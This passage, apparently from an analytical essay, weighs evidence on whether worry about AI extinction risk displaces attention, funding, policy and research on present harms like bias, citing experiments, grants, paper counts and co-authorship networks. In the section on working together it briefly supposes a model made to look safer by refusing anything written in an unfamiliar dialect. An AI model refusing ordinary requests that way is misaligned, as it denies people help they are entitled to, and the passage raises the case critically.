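|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 |
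| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (not significant) |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (borderline) |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 (not significant) |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously, and in the first experiment they also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. The one sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. In all groups, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and considered immediate harm more likely.

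This is the best direct evidence on public attention, and it counts against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. But participants could give both dangers an 8, while a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose. Five headlines are also very different from years of news coverage, and the participants were paid survey respondents, not people who set research budgets.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around harms already documented by researchers.

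### Laws and money

Present harm stayed on the US political agenda in the months after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, when any displacement should have appeared. President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which his successor has since revoked, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the most dangerous capabilities. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight discrimination by AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

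The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example of concern about extinction displacing concern about present harm. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said other international and national processes were better places to deal with bias and misinformation. That is a fair reason if ministers give those processes as much attention as they give a summit.

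Public interest didn't move away from present harm in 2023 either. After the spring, Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher than before, and several of the best-known critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers faster. However, ChatGPT had made people curious about AI in general, so interest in bias might have grown even more without the warnings.

The organisations that work on present harm didn't lose their funders. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $115,000 a year under a 2021 grant. The foundation also raised its yearly support for Gebru's research institute from about $330,000 to $550,000. In November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant,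 so they may have started considering some of these before the warnings about extinction.

The Ford grants are small beside the $336 million that Müller and Spielkamp cite for safety, though the ten foundations' pledge is not. Even a large gap would not by itself mean that safety funding had displaced funding for work on present harm. Open Philanthropy's donors were interested in existential risk, and if they had not funded AI safety, they might have given the money to pandemic prevention rather than to research on fairness. Displacement is more plausible for money not already committed to a cause, such as a government's general budget for AI research.

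Environmental policy is a partial precedent. Climate change gets much more international attention than air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Yet over the past decade, exposure to polluted outdoor air fell in richer countries, though it stayed very high in poorer ones. Governments can evidently make progress on a local, present harm while they debate a global, future one, but nobody knows whether the air would be cleaner if climate change had received less attention.

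Most of this evidence is from 2023, and policy has changed since then. Silva and Oduro describe a shift in political attention toward catastrophic risk, citing the laws on frontier models that the governors of California and New York signed in 2025. They also point out that most leading companies' safety policies set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for discrimination. A company must act when its model crosses a threshold, so such a policy doesn't require it to act if the model systematically disadvantages Black applicants for housing.

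A law on frontier models leaves laws against discrimination in force, but the officials who wrote it could have spent the time on something else. To show displacement, someone would have to find a proposal on present harm that lawmakers dropped or delayed because they were working on catastrophic risk. Neither the general complaint nor the gap in company policies is evidence of that.

### What happened to ethics research

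Ethics papers stayed at 5–7% of conference papers while safety's share grew, and their number nearly quadrupled, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025. Ethics research would have shrunk if safety had grown mainly by drawing researchers away from it.

The trend is less reassuring at the machine-learning and language conferences, where the share of papers on ethics fell to 4.2% in 2025. The share was probably around 3% in 2020, since there were few ethics papers that year and about 40% of them appeared at the specialised ethics conferences. It therefore seems to have risen for some years and then fallen while work on safety was growing fastest. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but a shift of papers to the ethics conferences, which were also expanding, could have contributed to it.

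A steady share doesn't prove that ethics research lost nothing to safety research. Chatbots gave researchers many new reasons to study bias, privacy and copyright, so ethics might have grown well beyond 7% if safety hadn't been competing for the same students and reviewers. Researchers could test this by checking whether individual authors who used to publish on fairness have switched to safety. Neither Silva and Oduro nor Roytburg and Miller report such a test.

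### Separate groups

Safety and ethics researchers could work separately without either group taking anything from the other, just as cardiologists and dentists rarely write papers together but don't compete for patients. There is better evidence that the two groups work separately than that concern about extinction displaces concern about present harm, though the evidence of separation is easy to exaggerate.

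In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers. They labelled papers containing only safety keywords as pure safety and those containing only ethics keywords as pure ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, contained both.

They then looked at the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. According to their best-known figure, 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics. For every collaboration between a pure safety author and a pure ethics author, there were about 2.8 between two safety authors and 2.1 between two ethics authors:

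(2.8 + 2.1) / (2.8 + 2.1 + 1) ≈ 83%

If authors had chosen partners without regard to subject, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one group, so the preference is real. But the calculation leaves out the 51% of the 4,564 authors who have a mixed record. The figure therefore describes only collaboration among authors at the two ends of the field.

The true share of mixed authors may also be below 51%, because an author needs only one keyword from each list to count as mixed. Keywords are also a rough guide, since Silva and Oduro agreed with only about a quarter of the study's safety labels.

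Roytburg and Miller describe the links between safety and ethics researchers as extremely fragile because they depend on a few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and the best-connected 1% of authors appeared on 58.0% of these chains. When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among authors, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore comes from how scientists collaborate in general, since a small number of them write papers with a very large number of others.

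In the same comparison, chains of up to five steps connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The two groups are farther apart than expected by chance, but Roytburg and Miller's word "schism" is too strong for a difference of this size.

The split between safety and ethics researchers can do harm even if neither group loses money or people. Roytburg and Miller fear that each group gives policymakers only half of the advice they need. They say the International AI Safety Report largely neglects fairness, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics don't address catastrophic risk and offer few technical solutions. They also report a complaint that ethics researchers ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling engineers what to change.

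### Proposals for working together

In 2020 Andrew Critch already wanted to keep people who work against different very large harms from splitting over which harm is worse. If he is right that fairness research shows society can make demands of AI companies, that research also helps people who worry about extinction, even if fairness researchers don't believe in the larger danger.

Roytburg and Miller propose that the groups share tests, conferences and methods. A joint test could require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different demographic groups fairly. This would catch a developer who makes a model safer by having it refuse anything written in an unfamiliar dialect. The two scores would have to stay separate, because an average could hide a bad result on either one.

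Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two groups share their methods. Auditors could use interpretability researchers' tools for looking inside a model to find out why it discriminates. Ethics researchers have experience of involving the people a system affects, which could help safety researchers when they write about training AI on "human values" without saying whose. Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to organise joint tracks for papers that technical and social scientists write together and reviewers from both sides judge.

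In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose changing the definition of AI safety. They see three dangers in tying it to existential risk. Researchers who approach safety from another angle may feel excluded, the public may think the field deals only with extinction, and people who doubt predictions of extinction may resist safety measures they would otherwise accept. They prefer to treat AI safety as part of the long tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, with existential risk remaining a legitimate subject within it.

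A broader definition of safety would make cooperation easier, since an engineer and a sceptic can agree that a system must be reliable without agreeing about superintelligence. But people worried about extinction have reason to fear that companies would count ordinary quality control as safety and do little else. Silva and Oduro have the opposite worry, and warn against reading their results as a case for absorbing race research into safety "on safety's existing terms". Moving a paper on racial bias to a conference's safety track doesn't make the research better at protecting people.

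Changing a company's obligations would do more. NVIDIA's safety policy lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" among its risks and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere's policy covers discriminatory results in ordinary use. Other companies could add a similar rule without changing their existing thresholds for weapons and loss of control. They would need more staff to do both. If they instead moved people from one kind of testing to the other, critics would have the clear case of displacement they have so far lacked.
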